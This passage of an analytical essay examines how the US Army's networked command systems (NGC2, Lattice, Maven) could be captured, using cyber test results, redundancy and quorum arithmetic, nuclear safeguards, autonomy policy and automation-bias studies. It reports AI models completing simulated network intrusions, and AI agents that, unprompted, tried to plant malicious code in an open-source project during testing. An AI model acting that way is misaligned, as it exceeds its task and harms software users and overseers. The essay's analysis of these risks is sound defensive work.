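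Half of the 12 systems passed, compared with 30 percent over the previous nine years, but 12 is a small sample. If the true rate were still 30 percent, six or more would pass about 12 percent of the time by chance. The tests also cover physical threats, and a system can fail because an enemy could disable it, so the results don't show how many weapons an intruder could direct. Neither Maven nor NGC2 has its own chapter in the report.

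The tests may understate the danger from updates. DOT&E lists networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testing among the limitations, and it recommends cyber assessments of "software factories", the teams and tools that produce military software, and of their suppliers. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers 49 assessments from fiscal year 2022, reports that staff shortages limited how well its testers could imitate a state's hackers. It also reports that even partial zero trust helped to protect important missions when well-trained defenders used it.

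AI is likely to give more people the skills for such an intrusion. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks with weaknesses planted by experts. On one range, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step intrusion into a company in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete that range. GPT-5.5 failed on another range, which simulates an industrial control system.

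Those results date from spring 2026 and may already understate what models can do. AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and its performance was still improving at that limit. In 2025, models that anyone can download trailed the best ones by 6 to 10 months. That gap has since narrowed, though AISI cautions that downloadable models may not match the latest jumps as quickly.

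A defended military network is much harder than these ranges in several ways:

- The model starts with access to the simulated network, while an outsider has to get into a military network that may have no connection to the internet.
- The ranges have no defenders who fight back and few of the security tools that a real network would have.
- The model pays no penalty for setting off alarms.
- The model succeeds when it completes the intrusion, while a captor would have to stay hidden and then send orders that soldiers believe.

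AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once it has access. This finding has little bearing on SIPRNet. It may apply more to the suppliers, because a small company that writes one of NGC2's applications probably has an office network more like the simulated one. The Army's reviewers would still check that company's software before it reached the field, but the reviewers at SolarWinds' customers didn't stop the tainted updates.

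AI systems can also attack the software supply without being told to. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine test had tried to put malicious code into an open-source project (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*).

Defenders can use the same models. AISI spent two weeks using several of them to look for mistakes in a test version of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. Defenders have an advantage because they can search their own code with permission and without time pressure before it reaches the field, but they lose that advantage if they don't have the staff to fix what they find.

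### One well-defended system or many neglected ones

When the parts of a network share software, a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them. The Army's old command systems came from 17 separate programs, according to Defense News' *Anduril wins $100M deal to build US Army's next-gen C2 ecosystem* (2025). An intruder who found a flaw in the artillery system would often have had to find another to get into the supply system.

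The counterargument is that nobody can defend 17 systems properly. Good security engineers are scarce, and the Pentagon already spreads its own thinly. GAO identified 434 organizations in the department that conduct cyberspace operations and 70 more that support them. It recommended that the department consider merging some of its cybersecurity providers, and the department agreed. One well-staffed team could find flaws sooner and send the fix to every unit at once.

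Suppose a common system replaces all 17, and its large team fixes a serious flaw in one week. During that week, an intruder has access to the equivalent of 17 systems, or 17 system-weeks of access. If the 17 instead stay separate and the flaw affects only one, whose small team takes six months to fix it, the intruder gets 26 system-weeks. By this rough measure the common system is safer, and for most purposes, such as keeping secrets from spies, it probably is.

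For capture, controlling many systems at once matters more than controlling one for a long time. Someone planning a coup would much prefer one week of control over every system to six months of control over the artillery system alone, because he needs many units to act, or stay still, at the same moment. A good defense also helps mainly against outsiders. The official who runs the update channel, or a minister who can replace that official, doesn't need to find a security flaw. A common system therefore lowers the chance that a foreign intruder gets in, but it raises what either a successful intruder or an insider can gain.

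### Would more suppliers help?

The Pentagon usually tries to avoid dependence on one company by using open interfaces, which are published rules for how programs exchange data. Any company that follows them can connect its software. Lockheed Martin promised open interfaces for its own NGC2 prototype, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed to Lead Army NGC2 Prototype Effort*. Nine more companies now have Army contracts to write applications. Vandier hopes compatible systems will let NATO countries switch suppliers if they're unhappy.

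This is a good remedy for high prices and poor software, and it limits what a supplier can get by threatening to withdraw. It protects much less against capture, because an army can use 60 vendors and still depend on one of them for everything important. Lockheed, for example, still leads the work of fitting out the 25th Infantry Division, but the division is adopting the common data layer that Anduril leads. The Pentagon can likewise change language models while Palantir's software still controls what data they receive and where their answers go. Fortune (2026) quotes Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, as saying of the Pentagon's models, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs".

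More suppliers also give attackers more places to break in. If each of 60 vendors has an independent 1 percent chance each year of sending out a tampered-with update, the chance of at least one such update is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45 percent. The harm will be small if each application can access only the data it needs, but it might have been large on the September 2025 prototype, where any authorized user could open everything.

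Having several suppliers would protect better against capture if the Army made them check one another. Suppose two companies each write a program that verifies strike orders, and each program has a 1 percent chance of being compromised. If a launcher accepts an order that either program approves, there is about a 2 percent chance that a false order can get through. If it needs both approvals, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000, as long as the two programs don't share a build server, a signing key or a piece of open-source code. But a fault in either program would then block real orders too. A commander in the middle of a war might reasonably reject that tradeoff, and the open interfaces in the Army's current plans don't require commanders to accept it.

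## Redundancy: what many nodes protect and what they do not

A division with 160 computers in the field can lose dozens of them and keep fighting. This redundancy protects well against denial but less well against capture, because a captor needs the computers working and each extra one may give him another way in.

### How a unit works when headquarters is out of reach

In a hub-and-spoke network, a sensor's data goes to a central site, which processes it and sends the result to the units that need it. An enemy can break the network by jamming the satellite link or bombing the site. Breaking Defense's *Decentralizing battle data* (2024) explains that Lattice Mesh instead gives frontline units their own translation software, which at the time covered more than a hundred types of sensor. A unit can read a nearby radar's data without going through headquarters.

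"Mesh" refers to both how the radios connect and how the computers share data. In a radio mesh, each radio passes on its neighbors' traffic, so a third vehicle can relay a message when a hill stands between a tank and its commander. The NGC2 prototype uses such radios from Persistent Systems, according to ASDNews' *US Army Selects Persistent Systems to Deliver NGC2 Network* (2025). Lattice Mesh runs over the radios and shares data among the computers. Each field computer can run Lattice and its applications locally, and Anduril tells outside developers to assume the network may drop out at any time.

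Suppose a cavalry squadron loses its link to the division from noon until three. In that time the squadron records 40 enemy vehicles that the division hasn't seen, and the division moves a boundary on the map. When the link returns, the computers exchange the updates each side missed. Most of these are easy to merge because only one side has changed each record. Under the rules in Anduril's *Publish entity*, the source that created a record owns it, and a new version replaces the old one only if it carries a later time, so a stale report that arrives late can't overwrite a fresh one. If two people have overridden the same field, the last change wins. Anduril says the picture "eventually becomes consistent", which means the copies may differ for a while but should match once the messages get through, except for anything an administrator has filtered out.

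These rules work tolerably for tracking a truck's position but would be dangerous for deciding who holds authority. Suppose headquarters puts a major in charge of the squadron's strikes at one o'clock, and at two the squadron's commander, who hasn't heard, gives the job to a captain. If the last change wins, the captain keeps the job against headquarters' wishes. If headquarters always wins, someone who has captured headquarters can replace the officers of every cut-off unit as soon as its link returns.

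The software could also make permissions expire unless headquarters renews them, perhaps every 72 hours. A stolen computer would then become useless within three days, but so would the computers of a unit that refused to join a coup. The Army hasn't said publicly how NGC2 settles conflicts over authority.

### What the 2026 exercises tested

The Army has shown several times that cut-off units can keep operating. At an exercise in early 2026, a simulated jammer cut a 4th Infantry Division squadron off from the division's cloud. Its soldiers kept tracking the battle, and they had to find the jammer without a satellite feed and attack it with mortars. When the link came back, the squadron's commander said, data flowed "seamlessly" in both directions (Defense One, *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype*, 2026). At the next exercise, the Army cut satellite and commercial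 communications and severed one unit from higher headquarters, but the division still found a target and fired on it, according to Anduril's account in ASDNews (2026).

Ivy Mass, held in Colorado in April and May, was much bigger. Military Times puts the network at over 160 field computers and 2,500 devices, while MilitaryLeak's *How Team Anduril and US Army Took Lattice Across the 4th Infantry* (2026), which closely follows Anduril's version, gives more than 130 computers. The devices were mostly the tablets that soldiers carry. Only about ten had been on the mesh at the previous exercise.

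Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* (2026) describes an opposing force with 11 cyber teams and a dozen high-powered jammers. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) explains that engineers also wired small devices into vehicles' communications to imitate jamming without transmitting anything. The opposing force did best when it degraded the network without shutting it down. Soldiers switched on their detection gear when they knew they were being jammed, but when the connection was merely poor, they blamed their own equipment and lost time trying to fix it.

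A captor could exploit the same habit. If he slowed the messages of a brigade that opposed him, its officers might spend hours checking cables. The Army says NGC2 will get algorithms to distinguish jamming from ordinary faults, but somebody inside the network could cause delays that look like neither.

In July, about 10,000 soldiers took the system to the Mojave Desert for Project Convergence. Axios reports that some temporarily lost access to parts of it because of connectivity problems. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* adds that hardware overheated, and that some soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in iced water over their antennas to keep them working. AFCEA, a military communications association, relays a more favorable account from officials, who said that connectivity stayed strong under constant attack and that soldiers took part in more than 2,000 fire missions. Both accounts could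 be true, since the links between headquarters may hold while individual tablets lose their connection.

Other soldiers kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use the tablets, so the whiteboards aren't evidence of outages. They are still a safeguard, because nobody at division headquarters can relabel a symbol on a whiteboard. Soldiers will probably stop using the whiteboards as they get used to the tablets.

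The exercises are decent evidence that NGC2 is hard to silence, but not that it is hard to capture. The cyber teams looked for gaps in the network and spoofed Wi-Fi passwords, but it isn't clear from the published accounts whether any team added a false commander or got a unit to accept a false order.

### Ten computers and two different risks

Redundancy can help against one danger and hurt against another. Suppose a division has ten command computers, or nodes, and each has a 5 percent chance of breaking down in a battle, independently of the others. The chance that all ten break down is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

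Suppose that any one of the division's ten command computers can issue valid orders to the whole division, and that a captor has an independent 5 percent chance of taking over each one. His chance of taking over at least one, which is all he needs, is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. With a single command computer, his chance would be 5 percent, so the nine spares make capture about eight times as likely.

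The division can reduce this risk by requiring approval from three nodes. To work out the captor's chance, subtract from 1 the chances that he gets none, exactly one or exactly two:

1 − (0.95^10 + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9 + 45 × 0.05^2 × 0.95^8) ≈ 1.2 percent

But suppose all ten nodes rely on the same program to check approvals, and the captor has a 2 percent chance of corrupting it. His total chance rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0115, or about 3.1 percent. Requiring more approvals now helps much less. If the division required five, his chance of taking over enough nodes would fall below 0.01 percent, but the shared program would keep his total chance at about 2 percent.

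The weakest assumption is that nodes fail independently. At Fort Irwin, heat affected many machines at once. If one battle in twenty takes place on a day hot enough to shut down all ten computers, the chance of losing all of them is at least 5 percent, not 1 in 10 trillion. The nodes also run similar software. Both divisions that tested NGC2 are moving to the same data layer and deployment tools, DVIDS reports. At Ivy Mass, soldiers used Anduril's Fleet Manager tool to update all of the more than 2,500 devices from one screen. Running the tool themselves made them less dependent on Anduril's staff, but it also means that one tool can reach every device. The public accounts don't say how many people can use it or whether an update needs a second person's approval.

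The assumption that every node has equal authority is probably too pessimistic. If any of 2,500 tablets could command the division, a captor with a 1-in-1,000 chance of taking over each would have a 92 percent chance of taking over at least one. Sensible permissions would let a tablet report what its user sees, request fire, and do little else. If only the headquarters computer could issue division-wide orders, the captor's chance of gaining that power would be 5 percent, however many other nodes there were.

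But an enemy could then stop all division-wide orders by destroying that computer, which is what the mesh is supposed to prevent. The Army therefore wants headquarters to be able to move. "We can now command and control from anywhere," Maj. Gen. Ellis, the division's commander, told Breaking Defense. If another vehicle can take over as headquarters, some procedure must give it that authority, and a captor would look for a way to trigger that procedure.

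The 40 percent figure also assumes that soldiers obey any order their screens show as valid. If they obeyed a false division-wide order 30 percent of the time, the figure would fall to 12 percent. Their decisions are not independent, since a battalion may find it easier to refuse after hearing that its neighbor has refused.

### Hubs in a network that is supposed to have none

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, by Albert, Jeong and Barabási, examines "scale-free" networks such as the World Wide Web and the internet, in which most nodes have few connections and a few hubs have very many. These networks keep working even when a very large share of nodes fails at random, because most of the failures hit nodes that few others depend on. But they are extremely vulnerable to an attacker who targets the hubs.

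*Least Effort Strategies for Cybersecurity* gives figures from *Error and attack tolerance*, published in 2000. A scale-free network stays connected after losing up to 80 percent of its nodes at random, but if an attacker removes the most connected 5 percent, the average path between the remaining nodes doubles in length. Crucitti, Latora and colleagues found the same pattern in *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*, using a different measure based on how efficiently nodes can communicate.

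A division's radio mesh probably isn't scale-free, because a vehicle's radio can reach only the vehicles near it. But NGC2's computing has hubs. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes Ellis's armored vehicle as the main hub at the exercise. Hubs carry the computing power that runs applications when distant links fail, and other vehicles, called "spokes", use those applications. A cut-off unit may therefore still depend on one nearby vehicle.

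Suppose 8 of 160 computers are hubs. An enemy who destroys eight computers at random has about a 66 percent chance of missing every hub, but one who can recognize the hubs can destroy all eight. If he quietly took over a hub instead, he might be able to choose what information its spokes received while they couldn't check it with the division.

The most important hub for capture might not appear on a map of radio links. Even if that map looks like a net, a map linking each person to every machine whose rules that person can change might look like a star, with an administrator at the center.

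### Agreement among machines that may lie

Computers can also protect one another by comparing messages. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out how many honest machines this takes. They imagined generals who can communicate only by messenger, some of whom may be traitors who send different lies to different people. The loyal generals must settle on the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, it must be his. With unsigned messages, they can do this only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals.

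Lecture notes from Imperial College London show why three generals can't cope with one traitor. The commander tells the first lieutenant to attack. The second lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying, or the commander is a traitor who gave them different orders. The first lieutenant sees the same two messages in both cases. If both lieutenants always follow the commander, a treacherous commander can make one attack and the other retreat.

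A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander told him, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same set of versions, so they make the same choice.

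By this rule, 160 computers could agree even if 53 of them sent false messages, since 3 × 53 + 1 is 160. With digital signatures that nobody can forge, a lieutenant can't invent an order from the commander, and Lamport and colleagues showed that the loyal generals can then agree however many traitors there are. But these proofs hold only if messages arrive. Under jamming, a machine can't easily tell whether another is withholding messages or has lost its link. Designers who can't count on timely delivery generally go back to the 3f + 1 rule, even with signatures.

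Lattice's published rules for merging data don't involve a vote, so one dishonest user's override can reach every node. That may be reasonable for map data, because voting takes several rounds of messages and a division's nodes can't vote every time a truck moves. The extra messages would be well worth sending for a change in who commands the division. The Army may already add a voting step for such changes, but it hasn't published one.

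Even a perfect vote only makes the honest machines agree with one another. If all 160 run the same corrupted program, planning for 53 faulty machines is no longer enough. If someone has changed the record of who the commander is, all the machines can follow their rules and still agree on the captor's order.

### What nuclear command keeps apart

Nuclear forces have faced this conflict for decades. Arceneaux, a political scientist, describes it as the always/never dilemma, in which weapons should always launch when ordered but never without proper authorization. Spare radios and backup command posts help ensure that an ordered launch happens. Locks and extra approvals help prevent an unauthorized one, but each can also stop a real order.

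Wellerstein (2020) found that in practically every nuclear-armed state, the authority to order a nuclear attack rests with one head of state. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes this authority from the ability to carry out the attack, which belongs to people much further down the chain of command. The two-person rule divides that ability. In an American missile control center, for instance, two officers have to act together to launch. Some weapons also have a coded lock, called a permissive action link, that keeps the warhead from arming until somebody enters the right code. A thief or a rogue crew would still need that code, which somebody else controls.

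These safeguards work well against some captors and hardly at all against others. An intruder who sent a convincing message would still have to get past the crew and, where there is one, the lock. A colonel whose men were loyal to him might lack the code. But according to another article in War on the Rocks, the American system focuses on preventing use before the president authorizes it. If the president himself is the danger, his order will pass the crew's check, because their job is to confirm that it is genuine.

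Someone could also deceive the president. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) considers the case where he immediately launches missiles in response to an attack that isn't real. He can't recall them, and Carnegie argues that time pressure makes the mistake more likely, especially if he thinks his only choices are to launch immediately or do nothing. A two-person rule among the launch crew wouldn't prevent this, because the crew would be carrying out a genuine order based on false information.

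It is unclear how separate nuclear command is from the conventional networks. GAO lists it as a separate system, but that doesn't establish whether it shares any satellites, sensors or suppliers with CJADC2. If it does, someone who captured the conventional network would still have to get past the locks and crews to use a warhead, but a false warning might reach nuclear command through the shared parts. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, argues that modernization should put more emphasis on assuring control and on avoiding accidents and unwise use.

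A conventional army couldn't copy the nuclear rules in full. A president may go a whole term without ordering a nuclear strike, while soldiers took part in more than 2,000 fire missions at Project Convergence alone. The second War on the Rocks article doubts that tight control can survive even a limited nuclear war, because no command system can reconcile it with the flexibility that war demands. Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability if they make the opposite choice and let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis. A cut-off squadron poses a milder version of the same problem, because a jammer can stop it if it needs headquarters' consent to act, while headquarters has no way to stop it if it doesn't.

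### What quorum approval costs

Nuclear command's two-person rule is a small quorum. A battle network could use a larger one for its most dangerous actions, with each approver signing a request and each machine checking the signatures for itself. If a central server checked them instead, it would become the single point of capture. For ordinary tasks, Anduril's public guide to Lattice describes a simpler process in which Lattice marks a task as sent as soon as somebody creates it. The guide mentions no second approver, though the Army could require one in the applications it runs on Lattice.

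The drawback of requiring a quorum depends on how many people are eligible to approve. In this illustration, each approver is reachable 80 percent of the time under jamming, a captor has a 5 percent chance of controlling each one, and all these events are independent.

| Approvals needed | Chance that enough approvers are reachable | Chance that a captor controls enough approvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 80% | 5% |
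| 3 of 3 | 51% | 0.01% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 10 | 99.99% | 1.2% |

Requiring all three of three approvers is very secure, but nearly half the time the order can't go out. Requiring three of five is both more secure than relying on a single approver and more likely to get the order out. The advantage shrinks if all five sit in one command post behind one antenna, because a single jammer can then cut them all off.

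Delay is harder to avoid. If three officers check a request one after another and each takes 40 seconds, approval takes two minutes. A truck going 40 kilometers an hour covers about 1.3 kilometers in that time. AFCEA reported that officials at Project Convergence measured the time to target in "minutes to seconds", so two more minutes could easily double it. Dan Driscoll, then the Army secretary, said in a U.S. Army release that whichever side can sense a target, process the data and strike fastest "wins". Commanders who believe him will be tempted to drop a two-minute check.

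A quorum is much less of a burden for actions that are rare and don't have a target waiting, such as appointing someone who can command a whole division, trusting a new signing key, or removing a brigade from the network. If a division made five such changes a day and each took three people ten minutes, the quorum would take two and a half hours of staff time and delay no strikes. These are also the changes a captor would most want to make.

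One of these changes can be urgent. If a missile kills the division's commander, his deputy needs his powers immediately, perhaps while half the approvers are out of contact. A quorum could approve a list of successors in advance. In an emergency, one officer could then promote someone alone, but only the next person on the list. Without a limit like that, a captor could declare an emergency and appoint whomever he liked. The list would have to be fairly long, because the same missile might kill the deputy.

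Officers who approve dozens of routine requests a day tend to stop reading them, and may sign because a colleague already has. A captor would then need to fool only the first officer. Requiring the quorum only for a handful of serious changes, such as removing a brigade from the network, makes it more likely that all three officers will read the request and that one of them will call to ask the reason for it.

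## From an order on a screen to a weapon that fires

An approved strike is only a message until a crew or machine acts on it. Someone who has captured a network and can send valid orders still needs them carried out, and the number of people this takes varies greatly between weapons. A howitzer needs several soldiers to load and fire it, while some counter-drone weapons need one person at most.

### What happens after the software proposes a target

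Suppose software at a division headquarters proposes a strike on an enemy rocket launcher. An analyst studies the imagery to confirm that it is a launcher, checks for friendly troops nearby, and compares the location with a list of hospitals, schools and other places that forces may not hit. A lawyer considers whether the attack would be lawful, which depends partly on how many civilians it might kill. An officer with release authority, the right to approve the use of a weapon against a particular target, then decides whether to strike.

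The table shows which steps, from the proposal to the damage check, someone could remove by changing a setting. The Pentagon hasn't published how it configures Maven or NGC2, so the table describes what software of this kind could allow.

| Step | Who or what does it | Could a changed setting skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing the target | Software or an analyst | No, but a setting can change which targets appear |
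| Confirming what it is | An analyst | Yes, if the software accepts an image detector's confidence score instead |
| Legal review | A lawyer | Yes, if requests no longer wait for the lawyer's comment |
| Approval | An officer with release authority | Yes for some weapons; for others, a setting can give the role to somebody else |
| Transmission | Software | Already automatic |
| Firing | A crew, or the weapon itself | No for a howitzer; yes for some uncrewed weapons |
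| Damage check | An analyst or an AI model | Yes, but the strike has already happened |

In the American system, the lawyer advises and the commander decides, so a commander can already overrule him. Software could strengthen the lawyer's role by holding every request until he has commented, or weaken it by sending him a copy afterward. If someone made the second change without telling him, he might take a day or two to wonder why nobody was asking for his advice.

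Release authority can also depend on how many civilians a strike is likely to kill. American commanders have at times used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", above which the decision went to a higher headquarters. If a network stores that value, raising it from 0 to 20 would let a colonel approve strikes that used to need a general's approval. Nobody would have to pressure the colonel, who might see the change as a sign of trust.

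### Guns and aircraft with crews

A gun battery can't fire unless its soldiers comply, but they usually know very little about their target. A HIMARS launcher, which has a crew of three, receives coordinates and a type of rocket, and the crew can't see a target 50 kilometers away. They might notice if the coordinates were in their own capital, or if the mission came at an odd time from a headquarters they had never worked for. A false mission against a plausible spot on a real battlefield would probably look to them like any other mission.

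A pilot is in a better position to object than an artillery crew. He often has a camera pointed at the target, he can talk to a controller on the ground, and he can bring his bombs home if something looks wrong. Ground crews also have to fuel and arm the aircraft first. But a pilot who drops a guided bomb through cloud onto coordinates he was sent may know no more about the target than the artillery crew does.

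A crew is therefore likely to catch an order that is obviously wrong, but not one that is wrong only because of facts the crew can't see. Giving the crew more information, such as an image of the target with each mission, could help it catch some mistakes, though whoever controlled the network might be able to choose the image.

### Counter-drone weapons and uncrewed aircraft

In November 2025, Anduril announced that the Army had chosen Lattice for the counter-drone part of its Integrated Battle Command System, which connects air-defense sensors to launchers. The company said Lattice would combine the sensor data and manage "automated fire-control capabilities", according to Munoz's *US Army, Anduril reach deal on IBCS Maneuver programme*. OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations*, a machine-written digest of press reports, states that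 weapons working with Lattice had shot down target drones in a live-fire test at Yuma Proving Ground. The digest calls the process autonomous but doesn't establish whether a person approved each shot.

Defenders have a good reason to automate this job. A drone that flies at 180 kilometers an hour covers 50 meters a second, so a radar that detects it 5 kilometers away gives them 100 seconds. If the software needs 20 seconds to establish a track and the interceptor needs another 20 to reach the drone, the operator has a minute to decide. If 20 drones arrive together, the operator has three seconds for each. That is too little time to study them one by one, so the operator can either approve them as a group or let the system fire by itself and watch for mistakes.

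Such a system would be of little use for seizing a capital, because counter-drone weapons have short ranges and mostly hit airborne targets. But someone who captured it could use it to blind a loyal brigade. If he labeled the brigade's own drones as hostile, its air defenses might shoot them down without any soldier deciding to turn on his comrades. He could also switch the weapons to a safe mode and send his own drones over the brigade.

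Air defenses have killed friendly crews even when no one had seized control of the system. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet after the system classified it as an enemy missile, killing both men aboard. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery shot down a U.S. Navy Hornet and killed the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer in the second case told the crew to make the launchers ready, intending to wait before firing, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

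Uncrewed aircraft can pose the same problem at much longer range. In a test in December 2025, an Australian MQ-28 drone destroyed a jet-powered target with an air-to-air missile. According to Boeing, which makes the MQ-28, an operator aboard a crewed radar plane gave it permission to engage. The MQ-28 wasn't using Lattice, but Lattice also assigns tasks to aircraft, and a drone under its direction could receive permission in much the same form, as a valid message from an account with the right role. A captor with that account wouldn't have to persuade a pilot to fire. Mechanics would still have to fuel and arm the drone, but they would do so before anyone chose the target, so they would have no chance to refuse an unlawful one.

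Sometimes only a rule keeps a person involved in the decision to fire. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". A physical switch beside the launcher would be a much better safeguard than a software setting because someone would have to walk over and turn it, though this would also slow the response to an attack by 20 drones.

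### What American policy requires

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, when Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The designers of both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

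That wording doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It doesn't ban them, though a former official whose office rewrote it said in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon had believed it did. Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need this review if an operator supervises them, and this exception probably covers many counter-drone systems. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

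President Trump ordered a new version of the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5. He gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, and told it to review the directive every year after that. It isn't publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rushed update could weaken existing safeguards, including geographic limits, a way to terminate an engagement, and resistance to manipulation. He worried that a foreign adversary might cause a friendly-fire incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

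The memorandum also tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies manage this, it would make capture harder for a supplier. But it would not stop an official who can give that approval, and the supplier could no longer shut the system off if the official misused it. Early in 2026, Hegseth also adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

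Some offices responsible for applying the rules are very small. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, and by April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). GAO also surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 AI projects, a small sample that included some projects in early stages. Four said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

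The Pentagon is trying to field these weapons faster. On September 28, Hegseth told it to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. These reviews assess the legality of a type of weapon, not of a particular strike, and the department said the memo didn't change the rules for using the weapons. Two days later, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In early December, its leaders were still working through deadlines for setting it up, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

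Congress could require a human role by law, and a defense secretary couldn't waive that requirement on his own. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). But Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July to protest the Iran war, and the Senate hadn't moved it forward by late October (War on the Rocks, *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*). International law is unlikely to impose such a requirement soon. At talks in Geneva in November, governments agreed only to "elaborate" rules by 2028, and the United States had wanted five more years of work toward a nonbinding text, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that summarizes press reports.

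Maven may fall largely outside the weapons directive, because it proposes and manages targets but doesn't fire anything. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole software kill chain as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. This makes sense as a guard against capture, because someone who changed how Maven ranks targets could affect far more strikes than someone who tampered with one drone, yet it is the drone that would get the senior review.

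### One target every few minutes

Harper reports that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war. That is about one every four minutes. Terrill reports that officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. That is about one every three minutes. Both figures come from officials who were praising the system.

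The averages measure how often strikes happened, about one every four minutes, and not how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because many teams could have been working at the same time. The average would be the same whether each review took three hours or 30 seconds. Three-hour reviews would have required about 43 in progress at any moment, which is plausible for a force that size. If each took 30 seconds, one team could have handled them all and spent most of its time waiting.

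Staff may also have reviewed many targets months before the war. The rate fell from about 500 a day in the first four days to about 320 a day afterward, which is consistent with commanders starting from a prepared list, but they might equally have run out of easy targets. A lawyer can consider dozens of targets at one airfield together, but might have only a few minutes to consider a moving launcher.

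The number of working hours people spent on each target and the number of the software's proposals they rejected would be much more informative, but the Pentagon hasn't published either. If reviewers rejected one in five proposals, they were probably doing something useful, but if they rejected one in 10,000, either the software was extraordinarily good or they had stopped checking. Officials say that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, or more than 4,000 a minute, so reviewers must rely heavily on what the software selects for them.

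### How people treat a machine's advice

If reviewers tend to accept whatever the software recommends, a captor who controls the recommendations may not need to remove the reviewers. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, and several experiments have measured it.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to a strike decision. Participants playing drone operators saw a quick series of pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. They then had to remember which symbol went with one of the pictures and decide whether to fire. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their minds. When it disagreed, they reversed their decisions 58 percent of the time in one study and 67 percent in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent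 to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

These people had little more than a blurry memory to rely on, and no lives were at stake. Professionals do better, but by less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 scans. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

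People also overlook what a machine doesn't report, which would matter if a captor wanted to hide something. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer that warned them about problems, and they knew that the computer was very reliable but not perfect and that their gauges were always right. These students missed 41 percent of the problems the computer failed to warn them about, while students without a computer missed 3 percent of the same problems. When the computer's advice contradicted the gauges, students followed the advice about 65 percent of the time, even though it was wrong.

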